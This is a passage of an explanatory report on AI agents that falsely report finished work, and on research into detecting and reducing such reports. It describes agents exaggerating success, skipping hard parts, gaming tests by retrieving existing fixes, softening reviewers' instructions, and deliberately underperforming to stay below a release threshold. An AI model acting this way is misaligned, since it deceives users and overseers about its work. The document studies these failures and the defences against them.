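Only 13 claims misdescribed the agent's actions, the kind of error that OverclaimBench measures. Agents much more often did some real work and exaggerated what it had achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. It delivered the requested update only after the user questioned the report. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

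In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, 679 of 6,623 reported failures involved agents claiming actions they had not taken. Such claims could be more common than this, because each category's share depends on what users noticed. A developer soon discovers that a program does not start, but may never learn that an agent skipped a file. Mittal and colleagues also found that users rated the most severe agent failures as the hardest to notice.

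After a user challenged a false report, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raise the average considerably.

### Apparent success and other explanations

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed an explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He argues that AI agents have a fairly general tendency toward "apparent-success-seeking": they try to look as though they have done well. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He doubts that the agents are deliberately sabotaging their work, and suspects the behaviour comes from a mixture of habits that scored well in training.

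Greenblatt bases this mostly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it described the result as an "additive approach". The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed.

The agents tended to skip the harder parts of a job, particularly those where failure would have been obvious. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually said at once that they had not. This suggests that they had the relevant information available when they wrote the report. But the question may have led them to suspect that something was missing, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they would have recognised without being asked.

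Greenblatt admitted that he gives agents unusually long and difficult tasks. He estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he was much less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge.

Lost context is a simpler explanation, but it probably doesn't account for all the false reports. An agent can handle only a limited amount of text at once and may lose track of what it has done during a long task. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached this limit. But Opus 4.6 tended to stop well before its limit, and the OverclaimBench files fit within the limits of the main models tested. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Lost context might explain why an agent miscounts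 a few files, but it can hardly explain how one proof became 240.

Agents may also describe what they expect to find instead of what is there. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step as a correct one and approved the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. An agent could make this mistake even if it were never rewarded for appearing successful. This could explain why agents miss some defects, but not why an agent would claim to have read files it never opened.

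Developers may also have encouraged agents to do less. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders preferred longer answers, which are expensive to produce, so developers then trained models to be concise. If they push this too far, models may do less than users asked. This could explain why agents stop early, but an agent trained to save effort could still say in one sentence that it had stopped.

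Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been too easy. If an agent always finished its work during training, honest reports and automatic claims of success would have looked the same and earned the same scores. The difference would appear only when users gave the agent longer tasks. False reports could then become common even though no grader had ever rewarded one.

Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were less likely to mislead users about an incomplete review. Some combination of these causes is likely, but poor grading best explains why agents not only leave gaps but also conceal them.

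### Claims passed up from subagents

An agent can divide a large task among subagents, which report back to it. This lead agent then reports to the user. Of the arrangements in current AI systems, this one most closely resembles the hierarchies of Soviet ministries and Chinese communes, because the lead agent's only information about the work may come from the subagents' reports.

Anthropic acknowledges in its description of Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents a run with a different model in which the lead agent gave a disk-cleaning job to a subagent. The subagent ran a harmful script and reported how much space it had freed. The lead agent adopted this report without asking another agent to check it.

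Even fairly reliable subagents can make a combined report unreliable. If each of seven subagents has an independent 5 percent chance of falsely claiming to have finished, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. A lead agent that trusts them all will then wrongly report that the whole task is complete.

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

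| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files covered | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews more thorough. The number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183, but a larger share of the incomplete reviews misled the user. This increase came from the Claude models, since nearly all the incomplete GPT reviews were misleading with or without subagents. Some groups were small; Opus 5, for example, produced only six incomplete reviews with subagents. The results do not show whether the subagents made false claims or the lead agents failed to pass on honest ones.

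False claims can spread between agents that share work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines ten fixes that agents in a working system had announced to one another. Forty percent of the claims about code failed a check that the fix was present and in use. In some cases, the agent may have made the fix correctly but named the wrong file. Either way, another agent that believes the announcement may skip its own precautions. The sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens.

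Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer checks more than the report. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes gave their reviewing subagents instructions that produced gentler reviews, and that persuasive reports misled some reviewers even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. In another case, he asked an agent to combine several pieces of work, one of which relied on cheating to get a better result. The agent did not mention the cheating until he asked.

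## Attempts to make AI agents' reports reliable, 2025–2026

The simplest way to stop rewarding false reports is to ignore the reports and grade the work. Where this isn't possible, developers can compare a report with the record of what the agent did, or give the agent a separate reward for admitting its failures.

### Inspecting the result

Some tasks leave a result that a program can inspect. An airline refund appears in a database, an edited document is saved in a file, and tests can show whether a bug still occurs. If the grader checks only these results, an agent gains nothing by claiming success.

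Someone normally has to write such a check for each task. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that devises its own checks for agents that operate phones and computers. After the agent stops, the verifier explores the machine to find where the application keeps its data. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, for example that a note contains certain words and that the application has saved it. It checks these requirements by reading files, querying databases and looking at the screen.

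The verifier treats the agent's completion message as an assertion that can suggest where to look but can't prove that a requirement has been met. It passes a task only if it has direct evidence for every essential requirement, fails it if two separate checks contradict any of them, and otherwise abstains.

The table compares it with an ordinary judge, a model that assesses the agent's run in a single step. A false pass is a failed task that the judge accepts.

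| Test environment | False passes, ordinary judge | False passes, VeriCUA | Tasks VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80 percent of the agents' false completion reports, more than the two-thirds needed to make honesty the better strategy in the earlier example of the 80-file review. But Sun and colleagues did not train agents against their verifier, and an agent trained that way might learn which false reports the verifier tends to miss.

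Many tasks can't be graded this way. In a live system, the surest test may be one nobody should run, such as issuing a real refund to see whether it works. Predefined tests also can't cover everything a user wants from a web page or a large, loosely specified program.

### How agents game the tests

Tests usually check only the finished code. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined how coding agents at the Chinese company Alibaba passed such tests. The tasks came from real software projects whose bugs had already been fixed, so an agent could sometimes find the existing fix instead of working one out.

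The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access where a task did not need it. Agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.32 percent of attempts. These attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, versus 60 percent for all attempts, so training would tend to reinforce the shortcut.

The team then added a monitor that read the agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. After each stage of training, another agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three coding benchmarks.

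| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a recognised shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed using a recognised shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone looking only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the monitor also decided which passes counted as shortcuts. If the agent had learned a trick that the monitor did not recognise, passes gained that way would appear in the first row.

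In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the opportunities instead. Their training system hides a project's history while the agent works and controls network access through a separate program the agent cannot modify.

Web pages need a different check, because code can run without errors and still produce a broken menu. When the Qwen team used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Using a judge that clicked through the page and observed the results avoided this problem.

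### When only one answer can be checked

Tests can show that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how this affects training. They asked models whether short programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward *r* only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. A model that answered "correct" earned a smaller reward *b* without any check, even when the program was buggy.

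If the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability *p*, looking for the bug pays better on average when

p × r > b

For example, if *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 1, an attempt is worth 0.7. Calling a buggy program correct is then worse than making an attempt if the reward for it is 0.5, and better if the reward is 0.8.

The researchers tested this rule in seven setups, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When honest attempts earned more reward than bluffing at the start, the model never ended up bluffing nearly all the time. Some models stayed honest even when bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, because training made them better at finding proof before they had given up looking for it.

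Simply raising the reward for finding bugs creates another problem. When an honest attempt was worth three times as much as a bluff, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding proof generously at first and reducing the reward once the model had improved worked better. On one set of logic puzzles, models trained this way gave the honest answer at least 67 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 15 percent for models trained at the final, lower reward from the start.

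The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and the false statements were about programs rather than the models' own work. But Bottman and Oblomkov controlled the rewards, so they provide more direct evidence that rewarding an unchecked claim can teach a model to make it falsely than studies of commercial agents do. In one setup, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had learned to bluff.

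AI judges can learn the same habit. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a model being trained to judge code that could earn high rewards by rejecting most programs, since 85 percent of them were bad. Its reward rose while its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The researchers then gave it little credit for rejecting a program unless it produced an input that made the program fail.

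### Comparing the report with the record

An agent's record can expose a false report even when nobody can test the result. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37 percent of coding agents' reports. They built a tool, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for such claims.

One report from their study shows what it has to do. An agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the lines of its output that began with "Checked", and told the user "All clean." FaithDetector would handle such a report in four steps:

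1. It takes the complete report and the record of the agent's work up to that point. It does not see later events, such as a complaint from the user.
2. It picks out the claims that the record could support or contradict, such as "All clean."
3. It compares each claim with the relevant part of the record, looking for the four kinds of error that the researchers had already identified, such as overstated success. Here the remaining output shows that the check ran, but not that it found no errors.
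4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

In this case a later check did find a formatting error.

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

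| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is an average that reflects both missed claims and false alarms, and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. The detector's main advantage was that it found 132 more unfaithful claims than the baseline. For example, the baseline missed a report's claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a "Load more" button.

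The detector can also require too much proof. It flagged an agent's claim that installing some software had created a particular file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

All the reports came from SWE-chat, the collection of conversations used to identify the four kinds of error. The researchers excluded sessions they had used during development, but the detector may do less well on other kinds of work. It also can't determine whether a claim is true when the record lacks the evidence.

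As a simpler aid for users, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) suggests linking a statement such as "the problem is fixed" to the action that checked the fix, and having the interface mark the statement if no such action exists. Some systems already link statements such as "I edited the file" to the action that made the edit. For research papers written by agents, *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that reruns the code to see whether it supports the reported results.

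Developers could also use a detector's verdicts as a training reward. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work, and checking the scoring with three reports on the same work: one accurate, one exaggerated and one too cautious. The cautious report is needed because an agent penalized only for false claims could score well by reporting almost nothing. They have not tested the proposal, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector might teach agents to evade it.

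### Rubrics that give less credit for confidence

Most LLM judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Judges tend to mistake confident wording for success, so Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to write a better rubric automatically in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A judge scored records of tasks whose true outcomes were known, and a program repeatedly revised the rubric to bring the scores closer to those outcomes. The researchers then tested the final rubric on new tasks without changing it further.

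On customer service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3 percent with a general rubric to 11.5 percent with the new one. This is a reduction of about a third, and a difference of only three attempts, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. Overall, the judge's verdicts did not match the true outcomes significantly more often with the new rubric than with the general one.

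The study used a small model as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might benefit more from the approach or might not need it. The approach requires few resources and produces criteria that people can read and correct, but there is little evidence so far that it works well.

### OpenAI's confessions

Inspecting results and records works only if a grader can find the evidence, but the agent may already know where it cut corners. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described an attempt to train models to admit when they had cut corners.

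After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a "confession". In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, including implied ones, explains whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

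Suppose the agent that read 11 of 80 files claims to have read them all, and a careless judge gives the report 9 points. If the agent then confesses, it keeps the 9 points and also earns the full reward for the confession. Denying the problem would not raise its score and could lose it the second reward.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of its misbehaviour that it hid or missed was higher. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, that share would have been 22 percent.

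### Why confessing might be easier than lying

The grader of a confession can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that telling the truth will usually be the easier way to get a high score.

They imagine a hard programming problem that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving and a 50 percent chance of faking successfully, so faking has the higher expected reward. When the model writes its confession, a lie may again succeed half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and a grader can check a specific admission much more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

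Grading therefore doesn't require knowing in advance whether the model misbehaved. Developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of relying on special tests of honesty.

One experiment supports the argument. The researchers asked a model for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and used a weaker model that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. The first model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever its real length, and this fooled the grader more and more often. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

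This is encouraging because the same weak grader produced opposite results for the answer and the confession. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. Word counts are also unusually easy to check, and a grader would find it harder to judge a confession that a security review had been superficial.

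### Objections to confessions

Confession training may make models more thorough rather than more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. Barak and colleagues found that after training, the model more often named the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure whether anything had gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers examined failed confessions and found no deliberate omissions before or after training. More complete confessions are still useful, but showing that training reduces lying would require a test in which the untrained model lies in its confessions.

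Nearly all of the trained model's failures came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes it had not noticed. This limits how much confessions can help with completion claims. In the SWE-chat study, few of the false or unsupported claims misdescribed the agent's own actions, and an agent that believes it has updated the right version of a program has nothing to confess. Confessions should help more with the behaviour that OverclaimBench measures, because an agent that knows it skipped 69 files can admit it.

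The model also keeps its reward for the false report. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not discourage it. A developer could use them to find and repair the tasks that reward false reports. But if the developer instead reduced the reward for every answer that came with a confession, models would again lose reward for being honest, and the argument that they will tell the truth would no longer hold.

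The results also vary between tests. In one, the model could see that it would not be released if it scored above 50 percent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After the newer training, its confessions seemed to get worse. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had been trying to stay below the limit.

A separate confession may be unnecessary. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation also improved its self-reports, and that training a special honest-only section of the output worked no better. The paper's own method puts an honest personality in a small set of extra weights. These stay off while the main model works, so the honesty training cannot affect that work.

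Researchers have also trained agents to report their own misconduct by calling a tool. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that being able to use such a tool does not make a model willing to use it.

### Laboratories' audits of their own models

AI companies now test for false reports before releasing models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found when GPT-5.6 did coding work.

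Anthropic published its results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a *System Card* (2026), a document released with a new model. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card, reports that 4.6 percent of the new model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That is a very large improvement, but it did not carry over to every kind of task. On OverclaimBench three months later, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, so a low rate on a company's own test is weak evidence that a model will report accurately on long reviews of many files.

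Anthropic also examined 886 sessions in which its own staff used Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the findings, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The audit found six recurring kinds of failure.

Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to lie when the businesses deploying it instructed it to.
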